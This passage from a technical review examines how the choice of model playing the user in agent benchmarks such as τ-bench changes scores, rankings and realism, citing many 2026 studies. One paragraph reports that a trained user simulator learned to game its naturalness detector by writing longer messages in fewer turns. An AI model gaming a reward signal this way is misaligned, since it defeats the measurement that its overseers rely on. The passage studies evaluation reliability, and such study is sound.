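The same agent's mean reward ranged from .644 to .796, a difference of 15 points, depending on which model played the user. The difference was 30 points in retail but less than 5 in banking, where the agent never scored above .46. GPT-5.4-mini accounts for about half of the overall difference, since without it the lowest mean would be .720.

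A high reward is no sign of a faithful simulated user. Qwen3.6-35B broke at least one instruction in 39% of conversations, against 16% for Gemma 4 31B, yet the agent did better with Qwen. Nor is price a good guide. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost ten times as much as Gemma 4 31B and was less faithful. (It ran without extended reasoning, because the test program did not pass on that setting, so the table compares particular configurations and not the models at their best.)

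In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated user broke its instructions. In almost 40% of all telecom conversations, the agent succeeded and the user broke its instructions. Whether these successes were undeserved depends on which instruction the user broke.

Jain and Sandhu therefore compared the agent's pass rate in conversations with and without each type of breach, separately for each simulated user and domain. Departures from the goal were fairly rare (134 cases), and the pass rate was .515 lower on average when they occurred. Early disclosure was the most common breach (480 cases), but the pass rate was only .043 lower on average when it occurred, and the median difference was positive (+.033). These figures don't isolate the effect of the breaches. For instance, a simulated customer may give up on its goal because the agent is already stuck, in which case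 the agent's own failure accounts for part of the .515 difference.

Early disclosure hardly affects the reward because an agent that would have asked for the customer's phone number anyway reaches the same final database if it gets the number unasked. But the agent then does less of the work that the task was meant to test. Among successful conversations, which all earned a reward of 1, the agent made on average 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the customer told it too much too soon. Across the seven simulated users, the models that were more faithful by the UFS tended to produce longer conversations (the correlation between the UFS and the average number of agent turns was .955).

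Early disclosure also has the most influence on the UFS. When Jain and Sandhu left out the criteria about it, Qwen3.6-35B rose from sixth place to third and Gemma 4 26B fell from fourth to last. A model that avoids early disclosure may still make things up, so the separate failure rates are more informative than the total for choosing a simulated user.

The study has several weaknesses. With one run per task, at a temperature of 1, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. The same model wrote the criteria and graded the conversations, so if it misread an instruction, it probably did so both times. One author checked ten tasks and 50 further criteria and judgments, but nobody repeated that check independently. A mechanical test in telecom suggests that the grader was too lenient. In 54 of 658 conversations the simulated customer failed to make a change to the phone that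 the task required, and 23 of those conversations had passed every criterion on the checklist. Some of the changes could be missing because the agent never asked for them. Finally, all the results come from a single agent, and how well a simulator keeps to its role depends on the agent it is talking to.

### Facts that change in the rewording

Distortion is a particular risk in sharded simulation because the simulated user usually rewords the shards. Laban and Hayashi found few such errors in the conversations they sampled.

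*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) found more errors by the simulated user when it examined failures on difficult tasks. The paper introduces AC3, a method in which a separate model cleans up the conversation before the assistant replies. Reading the transcripts, the researchers noticed that the simulated user sometimes made a shard ambiguous, altered a constraint or left out a critical detail. To test AC3 fairly, they had to set aside conversations that no assistant could have got right. They therefore had GPT-5 compare everything the user had said in each failed conversation with the original question and judge whether it was enough to solve the problem.

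GPT-5 attributed failure to the simulated user's messages in 3 of 23 maths problems, 6 of 25 programming tasks and none of 25 database queries. That is 12% of the total, but the total includes successful conversations, which GPT-5 did not review, so the share of failures is higher. If the paper's baseline scores describe the same conversations, about 11 maths and 22 programming conversations failed, and GPT-5 attributed roughly a quarter of each to the simulated user.

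This rate should not be applied to the whole benchmark, because the developers picked the tasks with the highest error rates, which would include any whose shards are easy to garble. On the other hand, they found that GPT-5 flagged only clear cases and missed borderline ones.

Another result from the same work helps show how much of the loss in conversation comes from the user's messages, which the original experiment left open. On the full set of 107 database tasks, GPT-5.4-mini scored 94.4% when it received the original question and 69.2% when it received the simulated user's messages without its own earlier replies. Early guesses cannot explain this 25-point gap, because the assistant no longer saw them. The likely causes are the wording of the messages, their order, or the splitting of the request into fragments. GPT-5 found no missing information in the database conversations it checked,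 so the messages may have contained all the facts in a form that made the query hard to assemble. At least for this task, the simulated user seems to contribute more to the loss than the audit alone would suggest.

### Keeping a record of the conversation

Teja and colleagues studied drift by testing the simulated user itself. They wrote 500 travel-booking workflows, each with instructions of about 929 words and 11 to 38 requests to make in a fixed order. The simulated user might have to ask for a hotel room on Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday, until one was free. It would then ask for trains on the same day at 6, 7, 8 and 9 a.m., switch to a taxi if all of them were full, and book the next taxi exactly one hour after the train.

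A script determined in advance which requests would succeed, and an assistant made the bookings and passed on the results, so each workflow had exactly one correct sequence of tool calls. The simulated user succeeded only if the conversation produced that sequence, with every detail right and no extra calls. The assistant itself made very few errors, getting more than 99% of the details right by the estimate of a model that checked its calls.

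With ordinary instructions, Qwen3 235B failed in 137 of the 500 workflows. Teja and colleagues then had it write a short private note before each message, listing the current task, the options it had tried and their results, the remaining options, and the next step. This method, called ReUST (Reasoning + User State Tracking), reduced the failures to 34. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the errors in the failed conversations. Its count of goal drift fell from 152 instances to 22, and its count of early endings fell from 136 to 34. Nobody compared these labels with human judgments, but the totals of 137 and 34 failures don't depend on them.

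Simpler aids either helped less than ReUST or lowered the success rate. Repeating the full goal at every turn reduced the rate from 72.6% to 64.2%. A free-text summary raised it to 80.0%, and ReUST raised it to 93.2%. One version of the note listed the options tried and remaining but not whether the last attempt had worked, and it lowered the rate to 35.0%. In about half of those runs, the simulated traveller booked a taxi and then kept asking for the other cars on its list. ReUST also needs a capable model. With it, DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 84.6% to 97.4%, but the much smaller Qwen3 32B fell from 25.2% to 16.8%.

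The wording of an assistant's replies can affect how many mistakes the simulated user makes, which complicates comparisons between assistants. Teja and colleagues varied only this wording. Qwen3 235B, playing the user, completed 62.8% of workflows when the assistant named the task and reported success or failure. It completed 92.8% when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt, apparently because it could see in the replies what it had already tried. In an ordinary benchmark, a terse assistant would therefore cause more mistakes by the simulated user, and those mistakes would lower its score. ReUST largely removed this dependence, with success rates between 90.6% and 96.0% across five styles.

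These workflows are much longer and more rigid than an instruction like Mei Davis's, so failure rates in τ-bench are probably lower. But a fidelity score measured with GPT-5.5 as the agent may not hold for an agent that writes in a different style.

### Swaps in two other benchmarks

In Singh, Saeidi and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Emotion-Bench*, the effect of changing the simulated user is larger than in UserProxyBench. This test has 580 tasks in ten domains, and the simulated customer receives an emotion, such as frustration or pride, along with the usual instructions. Singh and colleagues ran the whole test with Qwen3-235B as the customer and again with GLM-5.2. The scores are average success rates over three runs. (For MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3-235B Thinking, the last score is the mean of the ten published domain scores.)

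| Agent | Customer played by Qwen3-235B | Customer played by GLM-5.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 55.9 | 77.5 | +21.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.9 | 78.6 | +26.7 |
| Tracer-High-8B | 38.1 | 54.7 | +16.6 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 37.0 | 56.3 | +19.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 36.0 | 55.6 | +19.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.0 | 11.1 | +5.1 |

Every agent did better with GLM-5.2 as the customer, and all but the weakest in the table gained between 17 and 27 points. Facts invented by the previous customer model, Qwen3-235B, are unlikely to explain these gains. Singh and colleagues searched the failed conversations for customer statements that contradicted the task and confirmed 124, which they put at 1.1% of failed runs. Qwen3-235B was also the judge in this search, so it may have missed some. Even if it missed nine out of ten, these errors would account for only about 5 of the 22 points that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash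 gained.

A more plausible reason is that the simulated customers differ in patience. In this benchmark the customer can end the conversation because it is dissatisfied, and the agent then fails the task. The instructions describe the customer's mood but not how many unnecessary questions it should tolerate, so two models could both follow them faithfully and still give up at very different points. Simulated users that keep closely to their role can therefore still produce different scores, but only because of differences in behavior that the instructions leave open.

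*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulated user less freedom. Its 50 tasks come from a payments company's procedures. The simulated customer may carry out only one requested action at a time, and must then report the result and return control to the agent. If the terms of a transaction change, the customer must approve them again. Zhao and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B as the agent with four simulated users, three times per task, and its success rate varied only from 30.7% to 36.0%.

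The strict protocol may keep this range narrow, but the experiment is too small to show that the choice of simulated user makes no difference. Each percentage comes from 150 runs, so the range is from 46 to 54 successes. If the runs are treated as independent, each percentage has a standard error of nearly 4 points, and a real effect of that size could easily go unnoticed. The evidence for the protocol itself is also limited by a small sample. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in both roles, the simulated customer broke the turn-taking rules in 4 of 50 tasks under the first version of its prompt and in none under a revised version, but this difference could be chance (p = 0.125).

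Early disclosure made a large difference in BizAgentBench but almost none to the reward in UserProxyBench. When Zhao and colleagues removed BizAgentBench's simulated user and put everything the customer knew into the opening request, leaving only the required approvals for later, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate rose from 43.3% to 70.0%. The two benchmarks probably differ because of the kind of information involved. Any competent telecom agent will ask for a phone number, but an agent can much more easily forget to ask a business customer about a cap on fees or a minimum balance, and may then break the limit. Full disclosure is also a more extreme condition than a customer who volunteers a detail or two. Where finding out what the customer wants is the hard part of the task, a talkative simulated user could inflate scores considerably.

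### Equal averages with different verdicts

Results on individual tasks may change even when the average stays the same. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, tested sixteen systems on 555 customer-management tasks and repeated the whole test twice. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 tasks in both the second and third rounds, but 30 tasks had different outcomes in the two rounds. Because the totals are equal, 15 of those tasks must have changed from pass to fail and 15 from fail to pass.

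If b is the number of tasks that go from pass to fail, c the number that go from fail to pass, and N the number of tasks, then

change in the average = (c − b) / N

turnover = (b + c) / N

For Gemini, the change is 0 and the turnover is 30 / 555, or 5.4%. Comparing averages shows only the change, in which gains and losses cancel out.

This turnover arose under the benchmark's standard protocol, with GPT-5-mini as the simulated user, so it shows how much repetition alone can do. After a swap of simulated users, some of the changed verdicts would have changed anyway. To separate the two effects, let pᵢ be the probability that the agent passes task i with simulated user A, and qᵢ the probability with simulated user B. If the runs are independent, the expected turnover between one run with A and one run with B is

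T(A, B) = (1/N) Σᵢ [pᵢ(1 − qᵢ) + qᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

Between two runs with A it is

T(A, A) = (1/N) Σᵢ 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

and T(B, B) has the same form with qᵢ. Subtracting the average of the two same-user values gives

T(A, B) − ½[T(A, A) + T(B, B)] = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The right-hand side is 0 only if the swap leaves the probability of success unchanged on every task. The differences are squared, so a task that becomes easier cannot cancel out one that becomes harder.

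Suppose swapping the simulated user lowers the pass probability from 0.8 to 0.6 on half of the tasks and raises it from 0.6 to 0.8 on the other half. The average stays at 70%. Two runs with the same simulated user would disagree on 40% of tasks, and one run with each would disagree on 44%. The swap changes the pass probability of every task by 20 points but raises turnover, the share of tasks whose result changes between runs, by only 4. A turnover figure from a swap therefore means little without repeated runs with each simulated user. Banerjee and colleagues used this design, running three paired rounds with GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 as simulated users. UserProxyBench has only one run per task, so its results cannot show how much turnover comes from the swap and how much from chance variation between runs.

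Changes that cancel out don't matter to someone who only wants the average accuracy. But a developer who reads the failed conversations to find out what to fix may see problems that occur only with one simulated user or in one run.

### Whether the ranking stays the same

If changing the simulator shifted every agent's accuracy by the same amount, the agents' ranking would stay the same, and many leaderboard readers care mainly about the ranking. The simulator swaps in UserProxyBench and BizAgentBench cannot show whether the shift is equal across agents, because each used a single agent.

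In τ-Emotion-Bench, the same four agents scored highest with both simulated users, and Qwen3-1.7B remained far behind, but the top two agents switched places. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash led GLM-5.3 by 4.0 points when Qwen3-235B played the customer and trailed it by 1.1 points when GLM-5.2 did. GLM-5.3, which is from the same family as GLM-5.2, gained more from the change to GLM-5.2 than any other agent in the table. Agents might do better when the simulated user comes from their own model family, but one such pair is not enough to tell.

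The middle of the table also changed. Singh and colleagues point out that Tracer-High-8B, which they trained, beat two much larger models, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3-235B Thinking. It led them by 1.1 and 2.1 points when Qwen3-235B played the customer, but trailed them by 1.6 and 0.9 points when GLM-5.2 did.

Reversals this small can also happen when the simulated user stays the same. In CRM-Agent-Bench, which kept the same simulated user throughout, Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked first in all three rounds, but systems with similar scores changed places, and the rank correlation between rounds was between .869 and .934. Eight of the sixteen systems finished the first round within 2.9 points of one another. In UserProxyBench, most pairs of simulated users gave the same agent mean rewards that differed by more than 2.9 points. If two developers report scores this close but used different models to play the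 user, readers cannot tell from the scores which agent is better.

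## How cooperative simulated users are, and what that does to the score

When the instructions do not specify something, such as how many repeated questions a customer will tolerate, the model playing the user defaults to its trained behaviour, and most of these models were trained to be helpful assistants. Critics therefore often call simulated users too cooperative. The term covers several behaviours that do not always occur together, and some can raise an assistant's score while others can lower it.

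### Five kinds of cooperation

The table separates five behaviours and compares the simulated users of the two main designs.

| Behaviour | User in sharded simulation | Customer in τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| How much it tells per message | One fact at most | As much as the model chooses |
| Whether it answers questions | Yes, if a shard covers the point | Yes, if its instruction covers the point |
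| Whether it challenges mistakes | No | Depends on the model |
| How long it stays | Until an answer is correct or the shards run out | Until the model issues the stop marker or the agent runs out of actions |
| Whether it stays on task | Yes, and it supplies every fact if the run lasts long enough | Usually |

The user in sharded simulation is patient and always stays on topic, but it gives information sparingly and lets wrong answers stand. In the snowball conversation, it accepts "3 hours" without comment, although its prompt contains the fact about the melting. Neither "cooperative" nor "uncooperative" describes this user as a whole.

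A simulated user who gives more information per message usually helps the assistant, which then has to ask and guess less. Patience also helps, because it gives the assistant time for another attempt. Politeness about mistakes can hurt. If Mei's agent wrongly proposes to exchange the pet bed and she agrees out of politeness, the order's status changes and the run fails, whereas a blunter customer would have refused and prevented the failure.

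### People in place of the simulated customer

The most thorough comparison with human behaviour comes from Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people and, separately, 31 language models play the customers in all 165 tasks of τ-bench, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The human participants were US residents aged 18 to 80, recruited through the crowd-work site Prolific. Each read a task instruction, chatted with the agent as the customer, ended the conversation with a stop command and filled in a survey. Three separate groups of participants each covered all the tasks, giving 495 conversations.

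Zhou and colleagues compared the users' messages on four dimensions. Communication style covers features such as length and politeness. Information pattern covers how much of what the user tells comes early, and how many identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, each message contains. Clarification covers hedging, certainty and questions. Error reaction covers emotional words, accusations and changes of strategy. Some of the largest differences were these (UserLM-8B is a small model trained to write users' messages):

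| Feature | People | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Turns with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Identifiers per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Turns with hedging | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Turns with markers of certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) |
| Turns that change strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, gave these details in full sentences and added that it did not remember the order number. The person took eight turns to finish, and GPT-4o took three. In an airline task where the agent opened the wrong booking, the person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and moved on to another request.

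To turn each feature into a score, Zhou and colleagues use the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If M is the simulated users' value and H the human value, then

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

The result is 100 when the two values match. For GPT-4o's short turns it is 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7, and for its polite turns about 48. The score for a dimension is the mean over its features. Doubling the human rate and halving it both give 67, so a low score shows that a simulated user differs from people, but one has to look at the individual features to see whether it is more or less cooperative.

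The User-Sim Index (USI) combines the four dimensions, D1 to D4, with two other measures:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

ECE, the calibration error, measures the gap between success rates with simulated and real users. Zhou and colleagues adapted it from *Lost in Simulation*, by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues. Eval is higher when a model's survey answers are closer to people's.

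Zhou and colleagues compared the three groups of people with one another and found an index of 92.7. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Stronger models were not reliably more lifelike. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, slightly below Claude 3 Haiku.

Much of the gap between simulated and human users comes from communication style, for which GPT-4o scored only 31.5. It scored 84.4 for information pattern, where people scored 97.9. Whether a customer writes "please" should hardly affect the final state of a database, so GPT-4o's index value of 71.2 does not translate directly into an error in the agent's score.

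However, the agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models simulating the user than with people. Its success rate was 63.6% with people and 77.8% with the most favourable model. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated users who volunteer information, stay cooperative through errors and never become really frustrated.

The difference of 14 points is the largest among the 31 simulated users, so a typical one inflates the score by less. Some of the difference may come from people playing their parts badly. A participant who overlooks a condition in the instruction can make the agent fail, but that failure isn't evidence about real customers, who know what they want. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 screen out poor role-playing. In a trial of the screening, one of the researchers had rejected 2 of the 36 conversations that GPT-5 accepted.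 Role-playing errors therefore probably explain a few points at most, though 36 conversations are too few for a precise estimate.

The study also can't show which behaviour matters, because people wrote shorter messages, gave facts in smaller portions and objected more, all at the same time. An experiment would have to change one of these at a time to measure how much each contributes.

### A prompt that asked for more human behaviour

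Zhou and colleagues tried to make the simulated user less accommodating by giving GPT-5-mini a new prompt on 50 of the tasks. They told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask clarifying questions, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
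| Turns with hedging | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Turns with emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns that change strategy | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| USI | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness and early disclosure moved towards the human values, but hedging overshot. Emotional language became rarer, although the prompt explicitly asked for frustration.

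Part of the fall in the index is less serious than it looks, because the Dice coefficient magnifies small differences between rare behaviours. A fall in emotional turns from 1.3% to 0.7% lowers that feature's score from 100 to 70, but if the conversations had about ten user turns each, the difference is about three messages across all 50 conversations. The rise in calibration error is harder to dismiss, because it means the agent's success rates with simulated users moved further from its success rates with people. Zhou and colleagues consider the experiment too small to prove that prompting cannot work.

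### When the customer and the database disagree

After each conversation, the participants judged whether the agent had completed their task. Their judgments were only weakly associated with τ-bench's automatic reward (0.168 on a scale from 0, no association, to 1). They considered 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and the other qualities in the survey were also nearly the same whether the reward was 0 or 1.

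Some disagreement between participants' answers and the reward is expected. Participants could mark a task as blocked by company policy, and 81% of the conversations marked this way had a reward of 1, because an agent that correctly refuses leaves the database in the right state. Participants also had no target database to compare with, so a customer may leave satisfied after the agent has entered the wrong payment method, an error that τ-bench's check will catch. In other cases the check is wrong because the version of τ-bench in the study contained some faulty tasks.

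The agent reached the expected database state 77.8% of the time with the most favourable simulated user and 63.6% of the time with people. Both figures come from the automatic reward, so they don't show that the people were less satisfied than a simulated customer should be.

Simulated users' ratings of an agent can't replace a survey of people. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1, playing the user, rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than people did on a three-point scale, but was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete. A benchmark that asked simulated users for satisfaction ratings would therefore overstate how pleasant the agent is to deal with.

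### What the index can miss

The participants were role-playing and were mostly native English speakers in one country, and only three attempted each task. All of them talked to the same agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated the simulations for five of the models with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the models ranked in largely the same order, but no people took part in that check. The error-reaction dimension also needs caution because it counts emotional and accusatory words in all user messages, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

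A different group, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), tested in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* whether such measures detect a faulty simulated user. They replayed real sessions in which people worked with an agent on web apps, games and other products, and made the simulated user faulty in ten different ways. One version approved broken work, another revealed all its requirements in the opening messages, and another stopped early. They counted a fault as detected if the measure reliably gave the faulty version a lower score than an intact version from the same session.

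The measures adapted from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none of the ten faults, and those adapted from SimulatorArena detected six. Some combined scores from the existing tests favoured users who approved broken work. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose a set of measures that detects all ten, but they developed it with these faults in mind. The failure of the adapted measures suggests that a high index would be weak evidence that a simulated user complains when it should, but it does not invalidate the comparison on τ-bench, because the sessions are very different from customer service.

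### Users who object more than people do

Simulated users sometimes object at least as often as real users do. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) selected 1,777 assistant replies from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. In each reply, the assistant either clearly challenged or explicitly endorsed something the user had claimed. Language models then wrote the user's next message after each reply. One of these models, GPT-6.1 Sol, also judged whether each message, real or simulated, disputed what the assistant had said or insisted on the user's position.

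| Writer of the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

(The Claude models wrote messages for only about 200 of the conversations.)

All the models except Haiku pushed back more often than real users did. GPT-6 Luna pushed back about equally often whether the assistant had endorsed or challenged its view, because it reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. Luna disputed 21.1% of challenges when the assistant was right and 48.8% when it was wrong. For endorsements, the rates were 16.2% and 58.1%. Among real users, the rate rose only from 19.3% to 23.8% for challenges and from 7.2% to 12.2% for endorsements.

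In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees an object cross the edge. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, which was supposed to be playing that user, objected that the argument was wrong.

These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, because a customer with an order to return is in a different situation from someone defending an opinion about black holes. But Huang's results show that a simulated user can also make a conversation too easy by objecting mostly when the assistant is wrong, a useful signal that people give much less reliably. An assistant that gives in to every objection would look better with Luna than with people, since more of the objections would be justified.

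Instructing Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown made it correct its own claims less often, but it disputed incorrect challenges almost as much as before. Showing it real users' reactions to similar replies did not help. Huang's rates are also uncertain, because language models did all the labelling, and in a separate test the judge found only about 45% of disagreements. The table also excludes people who stopped replying.

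### Does sharded simulation understate the loss?

Laban and Hayashi argue that the losses in their experiment most likely underestimate those that occur with real users. Their simulated user always states its aim at the start, never derails the conversation, never gives up and has supplied every necessary fact by the end, whereas real users may not behave this way. These points are true, but they cover only the ways in which the simulated user makes the assistant's task easier, and leave out any ways in which it makes the task harder.

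Jay's simulated user starts with one shard out of five, so it discloses less in its first message than real users do. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) divided what users wanted in WildChat conversations into separate sub-goals. In conversations of up to six turns, real users mentioned 56% of these in their first message, while ordinary language models prompted to act as users mentioned 70–77%. The study excluded conversations in which the user sent only one message, so the average for all real users may well be higher than 56%.

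People also repeat themselves. In the same data, 38.8% of sub-goals came up more than once, and a third of users' messages only repeated earlier information. The sharded user, by contrast, is designed to reveal each fact once. But even the complete repetition in the SNOWBALL condition recovered less than a third of the loss, and people repeat themselves less systematically, which would presumably help less.

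The simulated user's silence about wrong answers could matter more. The RECAP condition recovered about half of the loss, but it combines an objection with a complete repetition, so the value of the objection alone is unknown. In Huang's figures, real users pushed back against only 12–24% of the replies that the judge considered incorrect, which suggests that many people would not object. But those replies concerned opinions and general claims, and someone who knows that Jay's snowballs are melting has a much better reason to reject the answer "3 hours".

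The simulated user's patience, by contrast, raises the score. A real person who believes the answer of 3 hours may thank the assistant and leave, so the conversation fails. In sharded simulation, the user continues without having to notice the mistake, and a correct answer two turns later earns the full score.

The real loss could therefore be larger or smaller than 39%, depending on which of these behaviours has the larger effect. The gradual-sharding experiment is evidence that the loss also occurs with more talkative users, but it does not show that Laban and Hayashi's average is a lower limit.

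### Models trained on users' own messages

Developers can train a model on what people write instead of prompting an assistant to act like a person. Naous and colleagues did this with UserLM-8B, which learned to predict the user's messages in WildChat. Models trained on conversations ordinarily learn to predict the assistant's replies.

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour, including UserLM-8B, than with people. They attribute this to poor role-following, because these models struggle with complicated instructions. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

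The measurements by Gul and colleagues support this explanation. On average, UserLM-8B conveyed 64.2% of its sub-goals, and only 47% when it had seven. It mentioned none in 31.2% of its messages. An agent cannot complete an order when the simulated user leaves out parts of it.

Such omissions can also make a score look realistic by accident. Let v be the share of runs in which the user conveys everything the task needs, a the agent's success rate in those runs and b its success rate in the others. The overall success rate is

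S = v × a + (1 − v) × b

Suppose an agent succeeds in 75% of conversations when the user provides every essential fact, and always fails when the user leaves one out. If the simulated user leaves out an essential fact in 15% of runs, S is 0.85 × 75%, or about 64%. That is almost the same as the result with human users in Zhou and colleagues' study, even though this simulated user might otherwise be as cooperative as the others. A lower score is therefore evidence of realism only if the simulated user also played its role correctly.

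Gul and colleagues tried to get both at once with UserLM-2.0. They first trained a model on users' messages in the same way as UserLM-8B, then let it practise in conversations with an assistant and rewarded it according to

r = r_quality × (r_coverage + r_naturalness + r_termination)

The quality term is 0 if the model copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message word for word or slips into the assistant's role, and a 0 cancels the whole reward. The coverage term is the share of sub-goals the model conveys. The termination term rewards the model for ending the conversation once it has conveyed all the sub-goals and penalises it for ending earlier. For naturalness, a small detector classifies conversations as real or simulated, and the model earns the reward if its conversation is classified as real. Against a fixed detector, the model learned within 75 training steps to earn this reward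 by writing longer messages in fewer turns, so the researchers retrained the detector every 25 steps.

They then tested the models on 2,000 tasks. A conversation counted as valid if it passed the quality check, ended properly, conveyed at least 80% of the sub-goals and passed at least one of three detectors.

| User | Sub-goals conveyed | Passed as natural | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.8% | 4.9% | 3.4% |
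| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

UserLM-2.0 is much better than its predecessor on both measures, and its first messages reveal less than those of the prompted models. But the naturalness figure overstates how natural its conversations are, because passing one detector is enough to score well. The strictest detector, trained separately against each simulated user, gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average 9.4% probability of being real, compared with 25.3% before the practice stage and 96.4% for real conversations.

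It also follows its role too loosely for a benchmark like τ-bench. When a task had seven sub-goals, only 12.6% of its conversations were valid. A conversation can count as valid even if a fifth of the requirements are missing, but one missing condition can determine whether a τ-bench task succeeds. Gul and colleagues trained and tested the model only in plain chat, without software tools, and did not measure how using it changes an assistant's success rate.

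### Customers made difficult on purpose

Other developers keep a general-purpose model and add specific difficulties. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes four: the user asks for a service the agent cannot provide, goes off on tangents, gets angry at failures and delays, or sends incomplete messages. It starts with a cooperative user that conveys its goal and the facts, and separate components then alter its behaviour. A tangent, for instance, is added to the ordinary message instead of replacing it. This matters for the score because the agent should fail only for handling the difficulty badly, not because the simulator lost track of the user's goal.

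Many benchmarks use a cruder method and add a few words about the user's manner to the instruction, such as Mei Davis's sadness and brevity. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to exaggerate such descriptions, and to very different degrees. When told to be extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o just wrote that it was really upset. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with these descriptions and 514 without them.

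As an alternative, Zhu and colleagues built 7,275 profiles of real WildChat users. Each profile lists concrete habits, such as leaving out full stops in short replies, mostly with examples from that person's messages. The profiles raised the average match between simulated and real conversations on four aspects of style and behaviour from about 7% to 33%, as judged by a model. They then ran τ-bench with GPT-4.1 as the agent and six models as the customer. The scores are success rates averaged over the six.

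| Instructions to the simulated customer | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with personality directions | 48.7% | 61.4% |
| Task only | 48.3% | 68.4% |
| Task plus a real user's style | 45.1% | 64.9% |

Removing the original directions raised the retail score by 7 points, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that exaggerated behaviour creates artificial difficulty. The results for individual models don't fit this explanation well. The agent's success rate rose from 60.5% to 77.2% with GPT-4o as the customer, even though GPT-4o hardly exaggerated. With GPT-5-mini, which exaggerated a great deal, it rose only from 49.1% to 50.9%, or two tasks out of 114. Perhaps some of the removed directions had made the tasks themselves harder, such as those that made a customer reluctant to accept an offer.

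Giving simulated users the styles of real people lowered the agent's average score by 3.2 points in the airline domain and 3.5 in retail. In retail, the score fell by 15.5 points when gpt-oss-20b simulated the user. Without that model, the average drop would be 1.1 points. According to Zhu and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b ignores system messages, including the ones containing the style, so its result is weak evidence of how realistic style affects the score.

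The failed conversations also show how difficult it is to make a simulated user harder to deal with while keeping it faithful to its instructions. In one airline task, the customer had to cancel two named reservations. The terse simulated user only asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four. In another task, the customer had to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but the hesitant simulated user agreed to cancel at the first offer. The simulated user partly caused the first failure and entirely caused the second. The prompt had given style the highest priority, which probably encouraged both. A third conversation is a fairer test of the agent. The customer demanded a refund in capital letters, and the agent mistook a request for compensation as a request to cancel.

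None of these methods reliably reproduces customers who leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated customers with 2,790 real sales conversations whose outcomes are known. After a sales pitch, the simulated customers never walked away, and they kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for the real customers. An agent that drives people away with pressure would therefore lose fewer customers in simulation than in practice.

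Letting the simulated user leave only partly solves the problem, because someone still has to decide how much the user will tolerate before leaving. τ-Emotion-Bench lets the model playing the customer decide, which may explain why scores changed so much when Singh and colleagues swapped that model.

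## Deciding which replies count as answer attempts

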